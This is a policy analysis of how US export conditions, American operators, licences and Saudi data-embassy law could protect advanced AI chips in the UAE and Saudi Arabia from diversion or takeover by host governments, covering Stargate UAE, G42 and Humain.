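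Khazna is Emirati, so the limits on foreign land ownership do not affect it. OpenAI and Oracle probably occupy the building under a lease or a service contract, though the companies have published neither. Their position would depend on the length of the contract, the grounds on which G42 can end it, and who may use the machines after it ends. Hajjaji mentions another arrangement, in which an American parent company buys the chips to keep control of export compliance. Microsoft's sites in the UAE seem closer to that model.

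### What the American operators control

OpenAI and Oracle, which operate the computers, can decide which jobs run, close accounts, and notice when a customer's use suddenly grows. A ministry that wanted more computing power would have to ask them for it. A Khazna technician without the right credentials could unplug a server but could not secretly run a ministry's work on it.

The operators depend on the host state for nearly everything else. At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Few private companies could replace a supply of that size if they fell out with the government. Threatening to cut the power could help the UAE win a dispute over a ministry's access, though actually cutting it would give the UAE no computing.

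The government also has influence over the staff. "Emiratisation" rules require companies to employ citizens in a growing number of technical and managerial jobs. According to Hajjaji, companies that break such rules in the Gulf risk fines, exclusion from public contracts and sometimes the suspension of their business licences. The government could lawfully put pressure on an operator by enforcing the rules strictly, and Washington might find it hard to object. Patel and colleagues recommend background checks and training to guard against bribery and planted employees, with help from American and Emirati intelligence agencies. Emirati help makes sense when the adversary is China, but in a takeover by the UAE those agencies would be working against the operator.

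The police and armed forces outside the fence are also Emirati. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Those troops are in the country with the UAE's consent, and none of the announcements gives them a role in guarding the data center.

An operator could be reluctant to refuse the government for financial reasons. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the completed cluster could connect every UAE government agency to the world's most advanced models, which would make the host state a major customer. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI has since signed more agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Lee adds that funds in the region were reportedly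 discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A company that needs the host's business and capital has reasons to agree to an awkward request and not tell Washington about it.

### The campus in December 2026

There is no public evidence that any part of Stargate UAE was running by early December 2026. On 18 November, Epoch AI listed the site's current power as zero and expected the first two buildings, totaling 200 megawatts, to be operational in December. It still listed the site as under construction on 23 November. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old by then, so the zero is partly an inference from company statements and typical building times.

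The partners first promised 200 megawatts for 2026 without naming a month. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, said the phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that more than 5,000 people were then working on the site. In September 2026, Reuters said only that the 200 megawatts were due "this year". The project therefore seems to have missed Al Mubarak's date, but the original target runs until 31 December and G42 has announced no delay. Khazna's record is a reason for some caution, since Epoch AI found that its similar data center in Ajman, probably the one for Microsoft, was running more than a year late.

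Some Emirati statements give a larger figure for 2026. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* refers to a first 500 megawatts on the campus, as do unnamed officials in TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. For Stargate UAE, the figure of 200 megawatts is much better supported, though it was still a forecast in December 2026. OpenAI, G42 and Mubadala have used it, as did the UAE's ambassador in 2025. The satellite image of November 2025 showed only two buildings under construction. Epoch AI estimates that each holds 100 megawatts and takes about a year and a half to build, so one begun after that image would not be ready before mid-2027. The 500 megawatts may include other companies' data centers on the campus, or it may be a goal.

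On 8 May 2026 the ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the "first batch" of chips had arrived in the UAE, but he did not say how many. Microsoft had already been using Nvidia chips there for some time, so he was presumably referring to deliveries under the 2025 partnership. Negotiations had delayed the chips for months. According to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*, Nvidia's chief executive was frustrated that Washington would not release them until the UAE had finalised its investments in the United States. The American government thus used some of its bargaining power to obtain investment, which does not make the chips more secure.

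In October 2025, G42 expected Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt within three years. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028. G42 was also discussing the campus's other 4 gigawatts with American companies at the time. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) named Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm among those in talks about joining the campus.

The Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that construction continued during the 2026 war with Iran after the companies took measures to protect their workers. But Iran's missile and drone attacks on its Gulf neighbours led officials to reconsider the single campus. Reuters' sources expected Stargate UAE to go ahead with better protection and the remaining capacity to be spread across the country. Officials were considering sites inside mountains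 for the most sensitive data, including data used by the military. An American operator would find it harder to supervise scattered sites than one campus, and harder still if some served the armed forces. The plan to spread out the capacity was not final, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

### Does operation protect the technology, or ownership?

Emirati officials argue that American operators help keep the chips safe. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" in which approved Emirati organisations accept security rules, regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments. He said the direct involvement of American companies would further protect the chips from diversion and unauthorised access. He also pointed to the advanced American weapons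 the UAE already operates and to its civilian nuclear programme, which runs under strict safeguards.

This record is good evidence that the UAE values the relationship and can keep to demanding terms. But weapons are an imperfect comparison, because a fighter aircraft soon becomes useless without a steady supply of American parts, while an AI chip can work for years with little more than electricity and cooling.

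American officials have focused mostly on the fear that chips will be diverted. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that server racks were "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" and that an inspector could simply count them. Patel and colleagues agree that inspections are essential, because anyone with physical access to a chip could make it report a false location. G42 is also testing a "Common Operating Picture", a system that uses cryptography to track the work on its clusters and show American partners who is using them. The system would help detect a gradual takeover better than counting racks would, because it could reveal a change of user. But Helberg called it voluntary. If G42 stopped providing the data, Washington would learn that something was wrong but would still have to decide how to respond.

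Critics reply that who owns the cluster matters more than who operates it. Just Security raised this concern about a site that G42 owned and American companies only rented. An owner can let the contract run out and choose another operator, or end it early and pay damages. If Oracle or OpenAI owned the chips, the UAE would have to expropriate them to hand them to another operator, and Washington could hardly treat that as a commercial dispute.

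The strength of that argument depends partly on the length of the contract. If the American companies have the right to operate the machines for longer than the chips remain competitive, G42 would get back old hardware, and its ownership would matter little unless it broke the contract early. With a two-year contract, it could take back chips with most of their useful life left. Ownership also makes little difference in an open seizure, because soldiers can take chips that an American company owns as easily as chips that it rents from G42.

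The critics have the stronger argument about takeover. An American operator helps guard against diversion and against unapproved use that it is willing to report, but only for as long as it stays. The July 2026 rule also made it easier for an Emirati owner to replace the operator. It removed the licence requirement for the UAE government and named companies, so they no longer need an American partner to obtain more chips.

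## The November 2025 licences to G42 and Humain and their conditions

In early October 2025 the US government approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle, but not for G42. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), a G42 spokesperson responded that the company could safely house, and own, the most advanced chips. On 19 November the Commerce Department accepted this for a limited number of chips and authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in their own names. The licence conditions mattered more because no American company would own these chips.

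### Thirty-five thousand chips each

*Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that each company could buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* is less clear, since it says both companies could buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" of the chips, which might mean a shared total. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) supports the figure of 35,000 each, because it describes the approvals as enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The combined limit is therefore 70,000.

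The word "equivalent" suggests that the licences limit total computing power, so either company could presumably receive a larger number of slower chips. It is unclear whether 35,000 refers to single processors or two-processor modules. The 100-megawatt figure does not resolve this, because it falls between the power that 35,000 of each would need.

Both companies had wanted far more chips than their licences allowed. G42 had sought 100,000 a year in earlier discussions, so its licence covered about four months at that rate. Humain had announced 600,000 over three years, so its licence covered about two months. Humain's licence was still large enough for its first project with Nvidia, whose initial delivery Chavez puts at 18,000 chips.

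The negotiations covered Emirati investment in the United States as well as security. Just Security notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the security terms mattered to the decision, though it does not prove that the purchase and the approvals were connected.

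### What the requirements probably contain

The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not describe them. It added that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. Officials may not have settled every detail when they announced the approvals. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the sale as part of a wider policy of "Compute Diplomacy", in which the US uses access to computing power to strengthen its partnerships.

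Other sources describe only some licence conditions. G42 told the CSIS researchers that its duties under earlier licences included inspections and reports of violations to BIS. According to Just Security, export licences also limited China's ability to use data centers in the UAE remotely.

In an announcement carried in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said that its own security system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the deployment of chips under the new licence. It said the system had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Humain does not appear to have published anything similar. In October 2025 Chavez found no public security agreement covering Humain's purchases from Nvidia.

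The November terms remain largely unpublished, but BIS has published a detailed set of requirements for a closely related programme.

### The Validated End User programme for data centers

Normally a seller needs a licence for each controlled sale. Under the Validated End User programme, BIS vets the buyer once and then lets sellers ship to it without individual licences. The programme already covered companies in China and India when BIS extended it to data centers elsewhere on 2 October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review each application. If they approve it, BIS sends the company a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions, and adds its name and sites to a public list.

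Emirati officials told CSIS that the programme was a promising step towards more predictable rules. According to Chavez, neither G42 nor Humain was publicly known to hold this status in October 2025. The rule shows what kinds of duties BIS considers suitable for a foreign data center, but the November licences may impose different ones.

Applicants must give BIS a list of current and potential customers. After approval, they must report twice a year on who their customers are and how those customers use the machines. BIS can also cap the computing power a data center provides to organisations or countries of concern. These conditions address remote use by Chinese companies, especially for training large models.

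Honest customer reports could also reveal a gradual takeover, but an applicant may leave customers off its initial list if the law prohibits naming them. A host government might be able to keep itself off the list by classifying its own use as secret.

Inspectors learn little from customer lists if the owner of the chips uses them itself. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher, told Transformer, an AI news outlet, in late 2024 that Middle Eastern countries could "just train AI models and send them to China". The programme addresses this partly through a technology control plan, in which the applicant states how much computing power each use will require. If a company declared a small medical project and then used most of its chips for it, inspectors would have a reason to ask questions, but they would still need reliable logs to find out what the chips were doing.

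The company must describe its physical protection, its cybersecurity and its rules on who may enter the building or log in. It also needs plans for vetting employees and for investigating and reporting incidents. Conditions may exclude people who work for listed organisations or for countries of concern. These measures address hackers, thieves and employees working for a foreign intelligence service. They protect less against the host state, whose officials may hold valid passes or be able to order the company to issue them.

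Applicants must show how they will keep Chinese equipment out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. The requirement is meant to prevent hidden access, for example through a network switch. It has little bearing on an Emirati or Saudi takeover, except that it could make the site more dependent on American and allied suppliers.

A validated company may use the chips only at its own facility in an approved country. Within that country, it may move them only to another of its own approved sites, and it needs specific permission to send them abroad. The rule is mainly meant to prevent smuggling and resale, but it would also forbid G42 from handing chips to an Emirati ministry or another local company. It is the programme's clearest protection against a takeover, at least on paper, but it may not cover a ministry that uses the chips as G42's customer while they stay in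 G42's building.

The half-yearly reports must list the chips received, with the date and recipient of each delivery. Inspectors can compare the list with the machines in the building, which helps to catch diversion.

Applicants must disclose their business and corporate relationships with government and military bodies, including organisations on US restricted lists. They must also report any material change promptly, even after approval. This helps BIS detect hidden owners and new partners. However, a company as close to its government as G42 might not consider a further increase in state influence worth reporting.

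The chips may not be used for any activity restricted by part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, among other things. This condition is much narrower than a general ban on use by the host government.

In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that an applicant's national government would need to give the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. This is the only duty that falls on the host state. The legal text is weaker, because it directs reviewing officials to consider the country's export controls but does not mention assurances. In a separate summary, BIS said only that the programme "may include" them. A promise from the UAE or Saudi government not to interfere with the machines would count as such an assurance, but the rule does not require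 one.

### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42's system covers many of the same subjects. The National's *Nvidia H100 chip will help UAE tech sector* (2024) described early work on it, when G42's cloud arm, Core42, announced that it would use Nvidia H100 chips in the UAE. Talal Al Kaissi, a Core42 executive, said the company had spent the previous eight to twelve months preparing an environment that would reduce the risk of diversion and unauthorised access. He called the deployment the first of several.

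In a later announcement, G42 described the Regulated Technology Environment as a "gold standard" developed with guidance from the American and Emirati governments. Its public description lists four groups of measures:

- Physical and digital access controls keep intruders away from the chips and the systems that run them.
- Screening and strict authorisation limit what employees and customers can do, which makes it harder to plant a spy or use a false identity.
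- Continuous monitoring and logging can reveal unusual activity.
- Segregation keeps the controlled machines apart from other systems.

All four could work well against an outside attacker. But in a takeover, G42 would be operating them on behalf of the government it was supposed to resist, or under that government's orders.

According to Semafor, G42's secure data centers also stem from Emirati concern about the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American authorities demand customer data that US technology companies store abroad. Encryption that stops those authorities from reading the data could also prevent an American inspector from learning what a ministry was doing with the chips. Inspectors would need enough information about each job to detect misuse, even when they could not read the underlying data.

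G42 proposes to address this with its tracking system, the Common Operating Picture. Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* quotes Helberg, the US under secretary of state, as saying the approach could be "unprecedented". G42's November 2025 announcement said the US and the UAE had already developed a common operating picture. But Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an American statement from April 2026 that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" one. The same statement called the Regulated Technology Environment "already operational".

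Most of what outsiders know about the environment comes from G42. The State Department acknowledged the company's progress in building it, and this is more than a routine courtesy because the US government had delayed chip sales over security. But neither government has published an audit, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work.

### Enforcing a condition after delivery

BIS can refuse to let chips leave for the Gulf. Once they have arrived, it depends on several weaker powers.

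Reports come first because they cost little and can cover every site. Part of their content is easy to check, because the Validated End User rule requires companies that reexport chips to a data center to report how many they sent and what they were worth. BIS can compare those figures with the data center's own inventory. Suppliers can't provide a similar check on how the data center uses the chips, so BIS relies mainly on the owner's account. An owner that is obeying the rules has little reason to falsify that account.

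BIS can check the account by visiting the site. It stations export control officers at several American diplomatic posts, including one in the UAE, to check whether goods are where the buyer promised to use them. An officer could count servers, compare serial numbers and ask to see logs. Validated companies must agree to such reviews in advance. But American officers have no police powers in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, so they need the company to let them into the data center and the host government to let them into the country.

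Under a policy that BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents an on-site check for 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts its access to American goods. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from those goods almost completely. A government that had taken over a data center could therefore use it for about four months before the Entity List process started, unless the US government chose to act faster.

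Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. By CSIS's cost estimates, the chips for a 100-megawatt site would be worth at least $2 billion, so the maximum fine could exceed $4 billion. G42's US business could be at risk, but the US government could struggle to collect from assets in the Gulf, and it would be hard to fine a government that had ordered the violation. Prosecutors could charge individual executives but could not arrest them in the UAE without Emirati help.

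BIS can add a company to the Entity List without the company's cooperation, but the listing hurts the company only if it still wants American chips, software or business partners. Listing G42 would also harm American firms. Microsoft owns part of G42, and OpenAI plans to run its models in a G42 data center, so both would probably urge Washington to find a milder response.

If G42 or Humain broke the terms of its licence, the simplest penalty would be for BIS to refuse the next one, which would require no trial or inspection. The small size of the November approvals helped Washington, because each company had much more to gain from future deliveries than from misusing the first. The threat would weaken as the companies accumulated chips, and it would fail if the host government had concluded that no more were coming. BIS can also suspend or revoke a company's status under the Validated End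 User rule, but the rule contains no procedure for recovering chips already delivered.

Enforcing these conditions requires staff. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026) reported in July that the head of BIS had described the agency's enforcement as understaffed. A few officers could count the chips at one or two large sites, but checking months of computing logs for signs of unauthorised use would take more people with different skills.

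### Could conditional supply create a lasting inspection regime?

Tim Fist, a researcher on AI infrastructure, told Transformer that supplying chips under such conditions could let the United States build a "chips-for-peace-style, multilateral governance regime for AI". The phrase recalls Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use and helped lead to international inspections. Under the AI version, countries that wanted American chips would accept reports and visits as a normal part of owning them. Each new generation of chips would give the United States another chance to check compliance and improve the terms.

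G42's behaviour offers some support for this. The company removed Chinese equipment and adopted stricter controls while seeking chips, although it had commercial reasons to keep its Chinese ties. It also hopes that other members of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, will adopt its monitoring framework. If several countries did so, inspectors could compare sites, and refusing a visit would look more suspicious than it does when each arrangement is private.

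Transformer also raised the objection that the results depend on the conditions and on how well Washington enforces them. G42's critics doubt that its promises are enough. A report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee cites allegations that G42 provided American technology that helped China improve its missiles. If the allegations are true, G42's own customer checks are a poor safeguard, and independent inspection matters more.

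The nuclear comparison also has limits. International nuclear inspectors work under agreements with governments, while an export licence mainly binds companies. Nuclear material can be weighed and leaves physical traces, but a computing job may leave no evidence except logs that the operator controls. An AI inspection regime would therefore need a direct agreement with the host government and records that the operator could not alter, neither of which appears in the published terms for G42 and Humain.

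Making chip supply conditional can still influence a government that expects to keep buying, and that may be enough to prevent ordinary diversion. It is much less reliable against a deliberate takeover, when the host government has already decided that the machines are worth a break with Washington. The conditions also last only as long as the United States wants them. Under the Validated End User rule, conditions on chips end if the chips no longer need a licence for their destination, although BIS can still review old records and punish earlier violations. In July 2026 the United States removed the licence requirement for G42, and according to Just Security the security conditions ended too. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same exemption, so Humain still had a reason to satisfy American inspectors.

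## Humain and its American partners in Saudi Arabia

Humain's November 2025 licence covers only a small part of what the company wants to build. Its goal is 3 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Saudi communications ministry, MCIT (2026), put the total capacity of the kingdom's data centers, for AI and all other uses, at just over 440 megawatts. Humain plans to build and own much of the new capacity and rent part of it to American companies. At many sites these companies would only be customers, whereas at Stargate UAE they are to run the machines.

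### A company with two state owners

The Public Investment Fund was Humain's sole owner until 1 November 2026, when the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of a 49 percent stake. The fund kept the other 51 percent. According to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a company blog post by Nexithon Technologies, Aramco is also contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets.

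The two stakes add up to 100 percent, so no American company owns any of Humain itself. Microsoft, by contrast, has a seat on G42's board, which gives it a chance to learn of a change of plan and object. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Humain's chairman at its launch, is also the prime minister. If the Saudi government wanted to use Humain's machines for its own purposes, no outside shareholder could obstruct it.

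### Who would own, run and rent the chips

Humain's oldest and simplest American agreement is with Nvidia, which announced in May 2025 that Humain would build "AI factories" of up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Chavez expected Humain to own and operate the whole system, which Saudi officials described as a sovereign asset for training national models. Some of the 600,000 chips in Humain's later plan would go to US sites, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Humain has not published the split, so the Saudi share could be much smaller than 600,000.

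Elon Musk's xAI is to partner with Humain to launch the first 18,000 chips. The two companies also plan to develop a site of more than 500 megawatts, according to a Humain announcement carried by Tech Africa News (2025). The site would be used to help train future versions of Grok, xAI's model, and to process users' requests, so usable copies of Grok's weights would have to be in Saudi Arabia. The companies have not said who will own or run the machines there.

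AWS has a stronger position. According to the same announcement, it is to deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in the "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Chavez reports that AWS will use its own servers, which suggests that it will own the chips, but who will own the buildings is not public. Humain is to build language models on AWS's system. AWS is also building a separate, ordinary cloud region in the kingdom for $5.3 billion.

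AMD and Cisco are forming a joint venture with Humain. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* describes a first data center of 100 megawatts, with plans to grow to 1 gigawatt. The partners have not said publicly whether the venture, Humain or a customer would own the chips.

| Project | Owner of the chips | Operator | Tenant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
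| Nvidia "AI factories" | Humain | Humain | Saudi users; xAI, probably, in the first cluster | Licence for up to 35,000 chips |
| 84-megawatt Nvidia expansion | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | Unnamed US customer for 50 megawatts | First 14 megawatts due to start in 2026; the rest awaits final agreements |
| AWS AI Zone | Probably AWS | AWS | AWS's cloud customers, including Humain | Announced |
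| xAI site | Not public | Not public | xAI | Announced |
| AMD and Cisco venture | Not public | Not public | Not public | Announced |
| Oxagon campus, Neom | Probably Nebius, for its part | Probably Nebius, for its part | Nebius | Under construction; preliminary agreement with Nebius |

A tenant of Humain may be a cloud company that rents a hall with power and cooling for its own servers, or an AI lab that rents servers Humain already owns and runs. If the Saudi state seized the site, the cloud company would lose property, while the lab would lose a service and Humain would keep the chips.

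### What is signed and financed

The most specific plan dates from October 2026, when Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), relying partly on The National, reports that a 14-megawatt first phase would use about 6,000 Blackwell chips, with installation due to begin before the end of the year. The other 70 megawatts would follow in mid-2027, using about 21,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips.

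The unnamed American customer would take 50 of those 70 megawatts, and Humain's cloud service would get the other 20. If the chips are split in proportion to power, the customer would get about 15,000, more than half of the expansion. Both parts of the Vera Rubin phase still depend on final agreements, and Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets or add to them.

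On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender known as Infra. That is a little over half of the amount foreseen in a non-binding framework from January, which was up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts. Only one of the loans is for chips, and it provides up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of computing, enough for roughly 11,000 chips at the density of the expansion's first phase. The other, of up to $373 million, is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt.

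The chip loan comes to less than $12 million per megawatt, while CSIS's cost estimates imply at least $20 million per megawatt for the chips alone, so Humain would need other money even for these 25 megawatts, perhaps from Aramco. Nexithon Technologies notes that neither side has disclosed how much Humain has borrowed or what it pledged as collateral. If it pledged the chips, a default could transfer them from one Saudi state body to another without confiscation, though the new owner would probably need American permission to receive them.

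Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, is Humain's first outside customer at Neom, the new region that Saudi Arabia is developing on the Red Sea. Humain is building the project in Oxagon, Neom's industrial city, with DataVolt, which develops, owns and operates data centers. In September 2026 MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that construction had begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts. Nebius would take up to half of those 100 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of 2027. But Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) calls the agreement preliminary, so it is not yet a binding lease.

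Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi contractor, has had its contract for other Humain data centers expanded from 50 to 250 megawatts, at a value of more than $2.3 billion. In Riyadh, Humain was still inviting bids in October for a 100-megawatt building with an estimated cost of $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). These are commitments to construction, or steps towards it, but they do not supply chips. Humain has visibly arranged to pay for tens of megawatts of computing, about 1 percent of its goal for 2030.

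### The US-Saudi AI partnership

In November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the two governments signed at least one agreement on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) devotes one sentence to an AI memorandum of understanding, which would give the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". "Foreign" most likely refers to China, since it can hardly include Saudi Arabia, the other party to the memorandum.

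Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic AI Partnership, which may be the same document or a second one. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) lists its subjects as AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities, investment and the supply of advanced semiconductors. It mentions security once, in a phrase about deepening "shared security commitments". It does not name any commitment, and it mentions neither inspections nor a Saudi promise not to interfere with American-operated machines.

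The Emirati framework of May 2025 also had little detail, but it at least included promises of security standards and a working group. Any detailed duties Humain has probably come from its export licence. The US-Saudi partnership could still be a basis for stricter terms later, because it binds the two governments, which a company's licence does not.

Washington has other means of pressure. During the same visit, President Trump approved a major arms package that included future deliveries of F-35 fighters, and the two countries signed a defense agreement. The kingdom raised its promised investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion. A dispute over a data center could put aircraft deliveries, spare parts and Saudi property in America at risk. That threat would matter more to the Saudi government than a fine on Humain, but carrying it out would also hurt American arms makers and Washington's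 position in the region.

### Which chips still need a licence

In December 2026, advanced AI chips bound for Saudi Arabia still needed a licence under the 2023 rule. The exemption granted to the UAE in July did not cover Saudi Arabia.

The export licence requirement depends on the destination as well as the buyer, so it also applies to American operators in Saudi Arabia. AWS needs a licence for the chips in its AI Zone, xAI for any it brings, and AMD for those it ships to the joint venture. Nebius would need one too, even though it is based in an allied country. Humain's chips for sites in the United States need no export licence, which may be one reason for putting some there.

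If the first cluster of 18,000 chips and the expansion of 27,000 are separate projects, they total 45,000, so even this small part of the plan would exceed Humain's licence for 35,000. The excess could be larger, because the licence limit seems to be based on computing power and a Vera Rubin chip is probably more powerful than a GB300. Humain may have obtained another licence without announcing it. It would need further licences for most of the 600,000 chips, or for the gigawatt with AMD and Cisco.

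Those approvals may become harder to get. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes worries in the Gulf that the upheaval at Nvidia after the fall of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 could make Washington more cautious about exports. Members of Congress were pressing to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. Saudi Arabia therefore had good reason that month to present itself as a safe place for American technology.

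### Data embassies and the draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia had already proposed data embassies, where foreign law governs the data, to address foreign companies' worries about its courts and security services. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the practice to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia wanted only to keep copies of government records somewhere safe. Saudi Arabia would extend the idea to companies and commercial computing.

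The kingdom's Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments for a month. Despite its name, the draft has little to do with AI itself. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), a "hub" is either a whole data center or a physically isolated, clearly marked section of one. The draft has three classes of hub.

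A private hub comes closest to an embassy. A foreign government, the "guest country", runs it for its own use and under its own law, after signing a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. The agreement would define immunities for the hub's staff, premises, communications, data and equipment. O'Connell (2025) writes in *KSA* that Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency, and that the kingdom would promise to safeguard the hub's connections and resources.

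In an extended hub, a company hosts data for itself or its subscribers. The guest country's law applies here too, and the two governments must also sign an agreement first. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* notes that the guest government would have to guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws and standards. AWS could in theory run such a hub, but the US government would then have to guarantee a private company's conduct. Lawyers also differ on the operator's privileges. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) interprets the rules for private hubs as applying unless the parties agree otherwise, while CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording unclear.

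A virtual hub needs no treaty. A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs it, and each customer's content falls under the law of the country where that customer is based, provided Saudi Arabia has approved the country. That country's courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the content, and Saudi authorities would help carry out their final orders. A virtual hub would suit an American company that rents computing from Humain. The company's model weights would probably count as customer content, which covers software and data that a customer stores or processes, but Humain's chips would not.

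Under the draft law, Saudi authorities could act on a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that hosting some content "could constitute, a harmful act against the Kingdom". The Council of Ministers could end the agreement or approval for any hub to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. Customers of a virtual hub would then have at least 120 days to move their data, while the bilateral agreement would set the period for the other two classes of hub. Under another clause, nothing in the law may prejudice the kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty.

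None of this appears to be in force. In June 2026, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* described the draft as still under review, and CMS's undated guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted. There is no public sign that its status had changed by early December, or that the United States had negotiated an agreement for a private or extended hub.

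### How much an embassy could protect

Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that political analysts and people in the industry expected the draft hub law to help Saudi Arabia obtain export-controlled chips, since foreign operators would keep authority over their own systems. The law may well make American officials more willing to approve a licence, but exporters would still need one because a chip in a Riyadh hub is still in Saudi Arabia under US export law.

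A hub would help most against a secret legal order. If a Saudi ministry told a data center's manager to copy an American customer's files and tell no one, the manager would have little ground to refuse under today's law. In a private hub, the manager could cite an immunity written into a treaty, and the ministry would have to break the treaty openly or give up. Many officials would give up, because an open breach would frighten away other customers. A virtual hub would help less, because its manager works for a Saudi company and has no diplomatic protection.

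The protection rests on Saudi Arabia's own legislation, which the king can change by decree. A treaty is firmer because repealing the domestic law would not cancel the kingdom's obligation to the other state. Yet under the draft, the Council of Ministers could end the agreement itself on national security grounds, which the Saudi government would define. The crown prince heads that council, so he could both chair the tenant's landlord and lead the body that revokes the tenant's legal status.

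Jurisdiction also does not physically protect a site. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran with the support of Iran's new leaders. The International Court of Justice ruled for the United States the following year, but Iran did not release the hostages until January 1981. A data center has an advantage over an embassy because its operator can delete the data and keep copies elsewhere, but the hardware has to stay where it is. A notice period of 120 days is ample time to copy a few terabytes of weights abroad, but it would not help a tenant renting Humain's chips keep that computing capacity. A tenant that owned its servers would still need the host's permission to ship them out.

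### American tenants and American operators

The Saudi sites that Humain runs itself would be the easiest of the Gulf arrangements for a host state to take over. A ministry that wanted more computing power could ask Humain for it, whereas at Stargate UAE it would need an American operator's consent. An American tenant would notice if its own machines disappeared, but it could not see what happened in the rest of the building and would have no right to the logs. In an open takeover, Humain could end the lease, and the engineers already running the cluster would still be there to run it. Humain, which the state owns, would also maintain the machines that store the tenant's model weights.

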